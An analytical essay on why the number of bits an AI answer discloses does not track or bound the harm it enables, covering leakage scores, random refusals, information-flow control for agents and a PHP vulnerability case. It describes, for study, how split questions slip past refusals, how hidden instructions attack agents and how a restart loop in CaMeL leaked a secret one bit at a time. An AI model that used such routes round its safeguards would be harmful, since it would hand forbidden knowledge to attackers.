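# Why bits of information disclosed do not track the magnitude of enabled harm

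## How information and harm are each measured

When an AI system answers a question about something dangerous, such as how to break into a power company's network, one might want to measure both how much information the answer gave the person who asked and how much more damage to expect now that this person has it. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded at Bell Laboratories in the 1940s, has a unit for the first quantity, the bit. The second is measured in deaths, dollars or other units of damage.

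Some researchers score AI systems by the dangerous information in their answers. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), for example, bases the score on how much the answers raise a recipient's belief in a forbidden answer. Calculating this score requires only the system and the recipient's existing beliefs, not a forecast of what the recipient will do next. But the number of bits disclosed does not track the harm they enable, because a fact worth a few bits can complete a dangerous task, while a disclosure of millions of bits can add no danger.

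### Counting bits

A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Suppose a safe's lock has 1,024 numbered settings, and a burglar thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. Learning that the right setting is an even number leaves 512 candidates, so the burglar has gained one bit. Narrowing 1,024 settings to one takes ten halvings, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power, so the combination contains 10 bits of information.

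Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave practical reasons for measuring information by how many times the possibilities can be halved (a logarithm) instead of by how many possibilities there are. Two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one, but the number of patterns they can store is the square of the number for one card. Taking the logarithm turns that square into a doubling. Shannon credited the word "bit" to the statistician J. W. Tukey.

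Most possibilities are not equally likely, so the general definition uses probabilities. The surprisal of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. An event with a one-in-eight chance carries 3 bits when it happens, and an event that was certain carries none. Entropy is the average surprisal over everything that might happen:

H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

If three possibilities have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, their surprisals are 1, 1.58 and 2.58 bits, and the probability-weighted average, called the entropy, is 1.46 bits. With only two possibilities, the entropy is 1 bit if they are equally likely and about 0.47 bits if the odds are 90 to 10. A fact therefore has low entropy when it has few likely alternatives. For example, the entropy of which of two doors is unlocked is at most 1 bit, no matter how much is behind the door.

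Shannon showed that entropy is the only measure of uncertainty, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three conditions. It must change smoothly with the probabilities, and it must grow with the number of equally likely options. It must also stay the same when one choice is split into two successive choices, with the second weighted by the probability that it arises. Shannon offered this result mainly to make the definition plausible and did not rest the theory on it.

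None of the conditions depends on what the possibilities are. If a burglar thinks a safe has a 90% chance of holding stationery and a 10% chance of holding diamonds, the entropy is 0.47 bits. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the entropy at 0.47 bits but gives the burglar a much better reason to break into the safe.

Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his measure of information. He wrote that messages frequently have meaning, but that their meaning is "irrelevant to the engineering problem". An engineer who designs a telephone line does not know which messages people will send over it and has to build for all of them. The design depends on the range of possible messages and how often each occurs.

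Information also depends on who receives it. A recipient gains log₂(posterior/prior) bits about the true answer, where the prior and posterior are the probabilities they assign to that answer before and after the disclosure. Suppose the burglar hears, correctly, that the owner always uses one of four family birthdays. The burglar's probability for the right setting rises from 1/1,024 to 1/4, a factor of 256, which is 8 bits. The owner's sister, who already knew about the birthdays, gains zero bits from the same sentence.

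Mutual information is the average reduction in the recipient's uncertainty over everything they might hear. This is usually what people mean when they say a system leaks some number of bits. Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2025) define the leak as initial uncertainty minus remaining uncertainty. Calculating it requires the prior and a table, called a channel, that gives the probability of each output for each value of the secret. For example, suppose an informant tells a burglar which of two doors is unlocked and is right 90% of the time, whichever door it is. The burglar's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the informant conveys 0.53 bits.

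Mutual information is an average, so it can obscure rare events. A burglar who tries one of a safe's 1,024 settings at random learns about 0.011 bits on average. Nearly every attempt only rules out one setting, but one in 1,024 opens the safe and gives the burglar all 10 bits and its contents.

### Measuring harm against what would have happened anyway

Enabled harm is the expected harm with the disclosure minus the expected harm without it. Expected harm is the damage in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, summed over all outcomes.

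If the safe holds $1 million of jewels and a burglar with a drill has a 1% chance of getting away with them, the expected loss is $10,000. Guards and an alarm could still stop a burglar who has the combination, so disclosing it raises the chance only to 60%, and the expected loss to $600,000. The disclosure therefore enables $590,000 of expected harm. If the safe holds $20 worth of stationery instead, the same disclosure enables $11.80 of expected harm.

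Now suppose the owner had taped the combination under the desk, where this burglar was certain to look. Reading the combination out to the burglar at the front gate would still convey 10 bits, but it would enable no harm, because the burglar would have had a 60% chance anyway. Bits measure the change from what the recipient believed just before the disclosure, while enabled harm measures the change from what would have happened without it. Enabled harm can even be negative, as it would be if the owner overheard the disclosure and changed the lock.

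People who assess AI systems more often speak of uplift, which is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to carry out a harmful task. If 5% of novices can complete a task with a search engine and textbooks, and 8% can when they also have the AI system, the uplift is three percentage points. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a classification of this kind that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2023. Its second level includes systems that can give instructions for building biological weapons but offer no significant improvement over search engines or textbooks. A system reaches the third level if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with those non-AI sources. Glukhov and colleagues also use a baseline, comparing what their simulated attacker can answer with and without the system's help, but being able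 to answer questions falls short of being able to carry out a harmful task.

Enabled harm also depends on who receives the uplift. A small uplift may add a great deal of expected damage if it goes to a competent group that is close to succeeding, while even a large one adds none if it goes to people who would never attempt the task.

Estimating harm from uplift requires a world model, a description of who the recipients are, what they know and can do, what defences exist and what damage follows. In the example of the safe, the world model included the drill, the guards, the jewels and the note under the desk. Dalrymple and colleagues use the term similarly, for a mathematical description of how an AI system affects the world outside it. They note that a requirement such as "never take an action that leads to a human being harmed" cannot be checked without a model that connects actions to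 injuries. Machine-learning researchers use the term more narrowly, for models that predict the consequences of actions so that a robot or other agent can plan. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys models of this kind. Such a predictor might form part of a world model in the broader sense, but the broader model would have to cover criminals and police as well as physical objects.

### What an inspector can check

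Someone verifying an AI system would much rather measure bits than harm, because measuring bits requires only the system, which the inspector has or can get access to. Measuring harm also requires a complete list of future users, with their skills and intentions, which nobody can provide.

Computer security has long checked systems instead of their effects. In *Noninterference*, a Purdue University lecture on a 1982 paper by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, a model describes what the system does, a policy states the security requirements, and verification shows that the system meets them. The model covers the machine but not the people who might attack it.

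The policy in that paper was noninterference, which means that a system's output does not depend on the secret at all. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a precise version for a machine that changes state as its users issue commands. The test compares what a given observer sees at the end of a sequence of commands with what the same observer sees when the machine is run again without any commands from users who must not influence that observer. The machine is secure if the two match for every possible sequence.

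No inspector can try every sequence of commands, since there are infinitely many. Rushby proves a version of Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem", which shows that checking single steps is enough. States that look alike to an observer must produce the same outputs for that observer and still look alike after the same command. A command from a user who must not influence the observer must leave the observer's view unchanged. An inspector can check a machine's transitions against these conditions without asking who the observer is or what the secret could be used for.

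The same approach now extends to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and uses software tools. The usual method is information-flow control. In its classical form, every value has a security class, and information can move only where the ordering of the classes allows (*SPA*, 2026). *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a small programming language for agents built on this principle. It proves a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, with the proofs checked in the proof assistant Lean. In a test on simulated banking tasks, where attackers hid instructions in the data that the agent read, the agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

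Noninterference requires a system to leak zero bits, which is too strict for many purposes. A login screen, for example, has to reveal whether a password was right, and that tells an attacker something about the password. Designers therefore tolerate small leaks and want to know how small they are. The size of a leak is sometimes easy to limit. A system that can give only eight fixed replies conveys at most 3 bits per reply, whatever the secret and whatever the recipient believed beforehand, and an inspector can confirm this by counting the replies. Garby and colleagues describe an agent system, FIDES, with an option based on similar reasoning, which lets yes-or-no values and choices from short menus past the checks because their possible influence is limited. The option was off during the evaluation of FIDES.

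Limits of this kind hold only if someone counts every reply. In another system, CaMeL, Garby and colleagues found that an observer could tell whether the security policy had blocked a run, which reveals one bit. One bit would be tolerable on its own, but the program automatically restarted blocked runs in a loop that the security tracking did not cover, so an attacker could extract the whole secret one bit at a time. The flaw was serious, but it was of a kind that an inspector can find by reading the program. Certifying a level of enabled harm would also require assessing the attacker and the contents of the secret.

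### The objection from consequences

In *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949), Warren Weaver divided communication problems into three levels: how accurately symbols are transmitted, how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and how effectively that meaning changes what the recipient does. He acknowledged that Shannon's theory, which measures information in bits, applied in the first instance only to accuracy. Harm belongs to the third level, because a disclosure does damage through what people do with it.

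Others soon tried to include the recipient's choices in measures of information. *Towards a Behavioral Theory of Communication*, a 1950s article in *Management Science*, defined the information in a message by how it changes the recipient's probabilities of choosing each available course of action. Bedford and Onsi (1966) told accountants in *Measuring the Value of Information* to keep the amount of information separate from its value.

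In "Information Value Theory" (1966, reprinted in Howard and Matheson 1984), the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard pointed out that if losing all your assets in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either event carries the same information. If each has a chance of one in 1,024, the news carries 10 bits in either case. Howard observed that most attempts to use Shannon's theory outside communications had "come to grief", and thought this predictable, because a theory that contains only the probabilities of outcomes, and nothing about their consequences, cannot describe how much an uncertainty matters to someone making a decision. Howard proposed valuing information by how much it improves the decision.

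The objection also applies to dangerous disclosures. The proposed remedy applies less easily, because Howard's decision maker gains or loses from their own decision. In the safe example, the burglar decides and the owner bears the loss, which may not equal the combination's value to the burglar.

The objection that bits do not measure harm can be read as a weaker or a stronger claim. The weaker claim is that bits do not track harm, so a disclosure with more bits may do less damage. For example, if one safe holds jewels and another holds stationery but has a combination one digit longer, disclosing the stationery safe's combination reveals more bits but is harmless. The stronger claim is that bits do not even bound harm, so limiting the bits disclosed would not limit the damage. This does not follow from the weaker claim. The fuel in a car's tank is a poor guide to how far the car will go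 today, since it may stay in the garage, but it does limit how far the car can go before refuelling.

The stronger claim requires showing that harm can grow without limit while the number of bits disclosed stays below a fixed number. The safe example shows this too. The combination contains 10 bits whether the safe holds a thousand dollars or a billion, so a 10-bit limit on disclosure does not by itself limit the owner's loss. If the owner can establish that the contents are worth at most $1 million, the loss is limited to that amount, but the owner has to learn this by checking the contents and could not learn it by examining the lock.

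## How an information-gain measure scores an AI answer

Many safety tests send an AI system harmful requests and count how often it answers one it should have refused. Glukhov and colleagues point out that people can often get what they want without any reply that such a test would count. In their example, a system refuses to explain how to scam the elderly but answers questions about which scams are common and how to gain someone's trust. Someone who puts those answers together has much of what the refusal was meant to withhold. The researchers' score, called impermissible information leakage, therefore measures how the recipient's beliefs change, even if no single reply should have been refused.

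### Scoring a change of belief

To calculate the score, evaluators choose a forbidden question and decide which answers to it are impermissible, meaning that they do not want the recipient to learn them. For a request for malware, the impermissible answers might be all texts that contain working malicious code. For a multiple-choice question, the only impermissible answer is the correct option. The evaluators then compare the recipient's prior for the impermissible answer with their posterior after using the system. If there is only one impermissible answer, the score is

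posterior × log₂(posterior/prior)

The logarithm is the number of bits gained, so the score is that number multiplied by the posterior. The burglar who heard about the four family birthdays gained 8 bits but ended with a posterior of only 1/4, so the score is 2 bits.

Glukhov and colleagues considered two simpler measures. The first compares how often the recipient picks the right answer before and after using the system. This is too coarse, because a recipient can become much more confident without changing their best guess. The second uses the bits gained without multiplying them by anything. It reflects changes in confidence, but it depends only on the ratio between the probabilities before and after. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so each is worth 3.17 bits, even though one recipient is now nearly sure of the answer and the other still thinks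 it is almost certainly wrong. Multiplying by the posterior changes the scores to 2.85 and 0.03 bits.

| Prior | Posterior | Bits gained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.17 | 2.85 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 3.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −2.32 | −0.23 |

The multiplication brings the score somewhat closer to measuring harm, since people are more likely to act on an answer if they believe it. But the formula still doesn't account for what they could do with the answer or how much damage would follow.

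When a question has several impermissible answers, the evaluators add up the scores for those answers only, whereas mutual information includes every answer. Suppose a recipient has no idea which of four options is correct, and the system convinces them of a wrong one. The recipient is now certain, so a measure that covers all four options gives 2 bits. Impermissible information leakage is zero, because the recipient is no more confident in the forbidden answer than before. Glukhov and colleagues regard this outcome as perfectly acceptable for the system's provider.

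### What judging single replies misses

The best argument for the score is that it measures how much a system adds to what a recipient already knows, including over many replies. A reply that raises a chemist's confidence in an answer from 90% to 95% scores only 0.07 bits, whereas someone who judged the reply on its own would give it the same mark whoever received it.

Suppose a burglar asks ten questions about a safe with 1,024 possible combinations, and each reply rules out half of the remaining candidates. No single reply reveals the combination, and a judge might well pass all ten. After five replies, the burglar has gained 5 bits of information, but 32 candidates remain, so the score is only 0.16 bits. The score reaches 4.5 bits after the ninth reply and 10 after the tenth. More than half of it comes from the last reply, which is reasonable because a nearly complete combination does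 not open the safe.

Some evidence suggests that disclosures do build up in this way, but it concerns private data, not dangerous knowledge. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) measured how much protected information an observer could collect from groups of AI agents over runs of up to 20 turns. Across 970 runs, the agents' behaviour had revealed 311 protected values by the last turn but only 19 by the end of the first, so a test that stopped after one turn would have missed the other 292. But most of those came out by the third turn, and the study found no steady accumulation after that.

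Glukhov and colleagues compare the problem to an older one in privacy research. Organisations used to remove names from data about people before publishing it, to keep those people anonymous, but a combination of the remaining details could still be unique to one person. Researchers responded with differential privacy, which adds random noise to published results so that no individual's data can affect them much. Glukhov and colleagues wanted a similar guarantee for AI replies.

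### Limiting the expected leakage

An AI system can give different replies to the same question, so the guarantee applies to the expected leakage, which is the average score of the possible replies, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a recipient thinks four options are equally likely to be correct, and the system either reveals the answer or refuses, with equal probability. The expected leakage is then half of 2 bits, or 1 bit. A reply that makes the recipient doubt the forbidden answer has a negative score, as in the last row of the table. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the average is never negative if the recipient's beliefs match how the system actually chooses its replies.

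The developer picks a limit, ε. The system meets the limit if its expected leakage is at most ε for every question a recipient might ask and every prior in a set chosen to represent the recipients the developer is worried about. Someone who gives the right answer a one-in-a-million chance could gain almost 20 bits by learning it, while someone who considers four options equally likely could gain only 2. Including very ignorant people therefore makes the limit much harder to meet, even though they may be the least able to use the answer.

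Recipients can also ask more than one question, and they can start a new conversation each time, so the system may not know what it has already told them. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each reply meets the limit ε, the expected leakage over k replies is at most

k × ε + a term for how the replies depend on one another

With a limit of 0.1 bits per reply, for example, 20 replies can leak up to 2 bits plus the extra term. The extra term is zero if, once the answer is known, knowing one reply doesn't help predict another.

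The extra term can be large when replies reveal more together than separately. Suppose one reply gives a random number between 1 and 1,024, and another gives the amount to add to it to get a safe's combination, wrapping from 1,024 back to 1. Either number alone reveals nothing about the combination, so each reply leaks zero bits. Together they reveal the whole combination, which is 10 bits, all counted in the extra term. Limiting what each reply leaks is therefore not enough unless the developer can also show that the replies do not combine like this.

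If the system can recognise a returning user, it could instead keep a running total. *PlanTwin* (2026), which protects private data when an AI agent uses a cloud service for planning, keeps a total for each object the agent handles and blocks any disclosure that would take it over a threshold. The total is a sum of weights, each based on how much a kind of detail could help identify the object. The paper does not present the method as a full information-theoretic guarantee.

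### Random refusals and what they cost

Glukhov and colleagues adapt a technique for protecting privacy in surveys into a method that is guaranteed to meet the limit. The system prepares its reply as usual but sends it only with probability t. Otherwise it sends something uninformative, such as an empty message. To set t, the developer calculates the largest expected leakage that any question could cause without the method, under any prior in the chosen set, and divides ε by that number. If the system already meets the limit, t is 1.

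If the largest possible leakage is 2 bits and the limit is 0.1, then t is 0.05, and the system answers one request in 20. The refusals have to be random so that they don't leak information themselves. If the system refused only when a burglar's guess was right, for example, each refusal would confirm the guess.

The limit is an average, so the whole answer can still get out. One request in 20 receives a full reply, and someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one. This is within the guarantee, which allows 2 bits over 20 replies, enough for the whole answer. To keep the expected leakage over all 20 replies to 0.1 bits, the developer would have to lower the limit to 0.005 bits per reply, and the system would then answer only one request in 400.

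Ordinary users face the same refusals. If an empty message is worth nothing to them, the system keeps only a fraction t of its usefulness wherever the developer applies the method, a loss of 95% in the first case and 99.75% in the second.

A cleverer method might do better than refusing at random, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a bound for any method that meets the limit. The information that an ordinary user can gain from a reply is at most the sum of three quantities:

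- the limit ε;
- the uncertainty that the user would still have about their own question if they knew what the malicious recipient wants to know;
- the information that the reply gives the malicious recipient about permissible answers.

A locksmith trying to open a safe for an owner who has forgotten the combination wants to know exactly what a burglar wants to know, so the second quantity is zero. Unless the reply also tells the burglar a lot about permissible answers, the locksmith can learn hardly more than ε. The bound is much looser for a customer who asks how much the safe weighs, because knowing the combination would not answer that question. It must hold for every forbidden question, so the one that overlaps most with what the user wants to know can set the limit on how much they learn.

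A developer who applies the same limit to all forbidden answers gives up as much usefulness to protect a trivial secret as to protect one whose disclosure would be catastrophic.

### Why every four-choice answer scores 2 bits

Glukhov and colleagues tested their score on questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a public test for AI systems with 4,157 four-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biological, chemical and computer security. Publishing the most dangerous facts would have helped attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to those facts, is closely related to them or forms a component of them. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high-scoring model is not necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to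 build a weapon.

Glukhov and colleagues used 744 questions from this collection. Automatic safety filters had flagged them as unsafe, although experts had not considered them explicitly dangerous. A smaller language model stood in for the recipient, and the probabilities it gave the four options before and after consulting the system under test represented the recipient's beliefs. In the first version of the study, which used 99 questions, average scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.95, depending on the subject and the simulated attacker's method.

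The central defect of the score shows up as soon as we calculate it for a question like these. A recipient who has no idea which of four options is correct gives each a probability of 1/4. If the system then makes them certain of the right one, the score is

1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits

The answer to any four-choice question scores exactly 2 bits if the recipient starts with no idea which option is right, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the options are about. A fact that is printed in any textbook and useless for an attack therefore scores the same as the last step that a capable group has failed to work out.

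The score rises if the test's author adds wrong options. With ten options instead of four, the same fact scores 3.32 bits, although it is no more dangerous.

Real recipients rarely consider every option equally likely beforehand, but this does not make the score track harm more closely. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous material from the data used to train AI models, gave three models the answer options for the biology questions without the questions. All three picked the correct option for 405 of the 1,273 questions. A recipient who is already 70% confident in the correct answer because the wrong options look implausible gains only about 0.5 bits from being told it.

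Recipients who start with a false belief can score more than 2 bits. On one question, the simulated attacker in Glukhov and colleagues' paper initially assigned 84% probability to a wrong option and 10% to the right one. Afterwards it assigned 98.5% to the right one, which scored 3.25 bits. That is more than six times the score of the recipient who guessed well. The difference comes entirely from what the two believed beforehand, and it would be the same if the question were harmless.

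Averaging over many questions makes the problem harder to notice. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 50 trivial and 50 dangerous, and the recipient knows none of the answers. A system that reveals only the trivial answers and a system that reveals only the dangerous ones both average 1 bit per question. If a third system reveals 25 of each, its developer could halve the average by withholding the trivial answers, without preventing any harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety tests, makes a similar point about offensive language, which is that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

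The same limitation applies to measures of how quickly a system leaks information. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) shows that the number of queries an attacker needs to discover a hidden property of a system is inversely related to how many bits each reply reveals about it. By one of the paper's formulas, finding one of 1,024 equally likely settings with at most a 10% chance of error takes at least 80 queries at 0.1 bits each, or 40 at 0.2 bits. These minimums limit how soon an attacker could find the setting, but they don't depend on how much harm the attacker could do with it.

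### Where consequences have already entered

Judgements about harm enter Glukhov and colleagues' score at one point, when evaluators decide which answers are impermissible. The paper describes these as knowledge that people would consider "dangerous, risky, harmful, or otherwise undesirable for an individual to know". Evaluators can't decide this by looking at probabilities. They need at least a rough idea of who might want the answer, what they could do with it and how bad the result would be.

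In effect, the evaluators give every answer a weight of 1 if it is impermissible and 0 if it is not. The score is then the sum, over all possible answers, of

weight × posterior × log₂(posterior/prior)

In the tests, people and software had set these weights before anyone calculated a score. Li and colleagues wrote their questions using threat models, which describe how an attacker might develop a weapon or break into a computer. The safety filters then picked out the questions that looked dangerous. The score can therefore be calculated from the system and the recipient's prior beliefs alone, but only after someone else has drawn up the list of forbidden answers.

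Because of this yes-or-no judgement, a system can write thousands of pages of poetry without adding to its score, whereas a plain count of the bits disclosed would be enormous. But it does not distinguish between answers that are judged the same way. If the owners of two safes both want their combinations kept secret, both combinations have a weight of 1 and each gives 10 bits to someone who learns it, even if one safe holds $1 million of jewels and the other $20 of stationery.

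Some newer tests try to measure the seriousness of an answer more directly. *FUSE* (2026) treats a model's performance on four-choice questions about hazardous subjects as a measure of "information-leakage risk", and scores harm separately by how usable the model's dangerous replies are. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) multiplies its score by a severity rating from 1 to 5, so a reply in the worst category counts five times as much as an equally usable and equally novel reply in the mildest. Five levels are better than two, but the losses from the two safes differ by a factor of 50,000. A gain function is a table of what each action is worth to the recipient for each value of the secret. It could represent a difference that large, but filling in the table requires knowing what is in the safes.

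## How a short fact can enable great harm

Suppose a vault has ten dials, each with 1,024 settings, and opens only if all ten are right. Each correct setting is 10 bits of information, so the whole combination is 100 bits. A bank employee has worked out nine of the correct settings, while a novice burglar knows none. An informant then tells both of them the tenth.

Each of them gains 10 bits. The employee's chance of opening the vault on the first attempt rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. The newcomer's rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁰, or from about one in 10³⁰ to one in 10²⁷. The tip multiplies both chances by 1,024. A limit on bits can sometimes limit that ratio, but enabled harm depends on the difference between a person's chance before the tip and after it. If the vault holds $1 million and whoever opens it takes all of it, the tip adds $999,023 to the expected loss from one attempt by the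 employee, and less than a billionth of a trillionth of a dollar to the expected loss from one attempt by the newcomer.

Burglars can also try more than once. The last two columns below show how long the search takes on average if a time lock allows one attempt a week.

| Settings known before the tip | Bits gained | Expected loss added to one attempt | Average search without the tip | Average search with the tip |
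|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | $999,023 | 9.8 years | 1 week |
| 8 | 10 | $976 | 10,000 years | 9.8 years |
| 7 | 10 | $0.95 | 10 million years | 10,000 years |
| 0 | 10 | under $10⁻²¹ | 10²⁸ years | 10²⁵ years |

The tip saves the employee about ten years. It saves the newcomer far more time but still leaves them with 10²⁵ years of searching, far longer than the age of the universe. For someone who already knew eight settings, it shortens a hopeless search to one that a patient burglar might finish.

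The time saved also depends on how fast the burglar can test a guess. If the lock accepted an attempt every second, the employee could find the tenth setting without help in about eight and a half minutes, so the same 10 bits would save minutes instead of ten years.

The time saved also depends on whether the burglar can test each dial separately. If each dial clicked at the right setting, the newcomer could test them one at a time and finish in about 98 years instead of 10²⁸. Learning a setting would then save about ten years, no matter how many the recipient already knew, so bits would track the time saved. They stop tracking it when the parts work only together, because a nearly complete answer then fails just as a completely wrong one does.

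*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) identifies a forecasting task for which bits are exactly the right measure of value. A forecaster states probabilities for the possible answers and receives a penalty equal to the surprisal of the true one. The tip cuts the employee's penalty from 10 bits to 0 and the newcomer's from 100 to 90, so it is worth the same to both. The paper notes that this equivalence fails for search, where value usually depends on how much work it takes to find a solution or whether the final choice is right. Burglars are searching, so bits do not measure what the tip is worth to them.

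### Bits the recipient already had

The employee could open the vault with 10 more bits only because they already had the other 90. A short fact often does great harm only because it completes something much longer. But a measure of this disclosure doesn't count the other 90 bits, which are already part of the employee's prior. Likewise, if a developer limits an AI system to disclosing 10 bits, the limit covers the system's answers, not what its users learned elsewhere.

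The developer could try to include the earlier bits and have the system refuse whenever a recipient's total would reach 100. But the system would then need information about which settings each recipient already has, and that information belongs to a world model.

The score Glukhov and colleagues propose multiplies the bits gained by the posterior, which partly solves the problem. If the evaluators forbid the whole combination, the tip scores 10 for the employee and almost nothing for the newcomer, who still has almost no chance of naming it. If they forbid only the tenth setting, both recipients score 10. The score therefore distinguishes the two burglars only if the evaluators have worked out what the complete task requires and include someone who already has nine settings among the recipients they test.

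The danger of a fact also depends on what the recipient already knows. Suppose ten informants each tell the newcomer one setting. The first nine together raise the chance of success to only 1 in 1,024, and the tenth raises it to certainty. If the informants had spoken in a different order, a different setting would have raised it to certainty, though each informant would still have disclosed 10 bits.

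### A flaw in a million lines of code

In many software security cases, a short fact might be the only thing an attacker is missing. In a program with a million lines, it takes about 20 bits to say which line contains a flaw, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. It takes the same number of bits whether the flaw misplaces a button or gives strangers control of the computer.

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 71% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Wiz, who ranked the findings among the most severe in the history of software. The flaws had existed for decades. According to the researchers, the hard part was showing that an attacker could exploit them, which took a chain of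 steps near the limit of what people could do. AI models made this much easier.

For two years, a few people had known roughly where one of the problems was. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*, an article in the Japanese trade press, reports that a developer noticed signs of it in 2024 while following up an outside audit. Nobody had found a way to attack it, so the developers prioritized clearer problems, and the repair stalled over disagreements about how to make it. In August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif showed that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. OpenAI independently identified the same cause that day, and the repair became the project's top priority.

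An attacker therefore needed both the flaw's location and a way to turn the flaw into a working attack. Once people and AI systems could provide the second, the location became much more dangerous, even though it was still the same 20 bits of information.

Fixing a flaw also reveals where it is, since anyone can compare a program's old and new versions and see which lines changed. @IT reports that the company Chainguard published repaired software before the official release. Attackers could then study the fix while most users were still waiting for it.

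The damage seems to have been much smaller than people feared. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* described millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. It attributed this partly to the attack being much harder to carry out on a live system than in a demonstration. Many organisations had also installed the fix or taken their sites offline. Others could not respond quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions past their support date. Further break-ins may still come to light, but so far the case suggests that a short fact can create great danger without necessarily leading to great damage.

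### Knowing that something can be done

A recipient may also learn that something is possible without learning anything about how to do it. A yes-or-no fact like this has an entropy of at most 1 bit, but it can still determine whether anybody tries.

Suppose a criminal group could spend $2 million looking for a weakness in a widely used cipher. If a weakness exists, the group has a 50% chance of finding it, and would make $10 million if it did. The group thinks there is only a 5% chance that a weakness exists, so it expects the search to bring in $250,000, less than it would cost, and doesn't start. Then a trustworthy source announces that the cipher has a weakness. The expected revenue rises to $5 million, and the group starts looking. The announcement gave the group only 4.3 bits of information and no hint about method, but it raised the chance that the group finds the weakness from zero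 to 50%.

With these figures, the search is worthwhile if the group thinks there is at least a 40% chance of a weakness. A group that starts at 39% gains 1.36 bits from the announcement and decides to search, while a group that starts at 41% gains 1.29 bits but would have searched anyway. The two disclosures are almost the same size, but only the first enables a crime.

OpenAI and Anthropic made an announcement of roughly this kind on December 5, 2026. They jointly disclosed that researchers testing unreleased AI models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Even the dates could help a rival estimate how much work the search takes.

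The remaining information is mostly about feasibility. A reader learns that weaknesses exist in the underlying mathematics and that current AI models can help find them. The statement also narrows the search a little by ruling out the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. This is far fewer bits than a description of an attack would contain.

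The announcement gives attackers a reason to search, but it could still reduce harm overall because it also gives defenders a reason to replace the vulnerable systems before anyone succeeds. Both companies are moving up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. Whether defenders or attackers gain more depends on how quickly each side acts.

The harm enabled also depends on what attackers would have discovered anyway. An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), cites a *New York Times* story that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. According to the joint statement, slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If that is right, some of the attackers who read the announcement were already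 looking for such weaknesses, like the group that started at 41%.

Even the existence of a secret can be informative. The October leak about PHP included the flaws' catalogue numbers, a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score, but these details were enough for the project to bring its release forward by a day. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes a 1939 telegram from Paris that a secretary at Columbia University in New York opened by mistake. It read "JOLIOT'S EXPERIMENTS SECRET". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who feared that someone would build an atomic bomb, concluded that Frédéric Joliot's group was studying nuclear fission. He wrote to Joliot to suggest that they might have to stop publishing.

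Szilard was right about the group's work, though perhaps by luck. Weart notes that Joliot had not begun fission experiments when the telegram's addressee left Paris, so it is unclear what the message was about. It meant something to Szilard because he already knew which experiments were worth hiding.

### Graphite in wartime Germany

Believing that something is infeasible can hold back an effort, and historians have long argued about whether this happened to Germany's nuclear programme. According to *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022), the historian Mark Walker concluded that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project because its officials and scientists thought nuclear weapons would come too late for a war they expected to win quickly. When captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima, they first reacted with "utter incredulity", according to the Allied scientist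 who had interrogated them.

A nuclear reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. Heavy water works but was scarce, while graphite was much easier to get. Whether graphite would work was also a yes-or-no question. Weart lists the finding that carbon is a suitable moderator among the discoveries that physicists in the United States kept unpublished in 1940.

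In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and concluded that it was unsuitable. His sample contained traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. After the war Werner Heisenberg, a leading figure in the German programme, blamed Bothe's experiment for turning the programme away from graphite. *Piles of piles* (2020), which compares wartime reactor research in several countries, also treats the measurement as an error, with neutrons travelling about 35 centimetres in Bothe's graphite instead of the correct 50. If this account is right, someone could have changed the course of the programme by telling Bothe that his graphite was impure.

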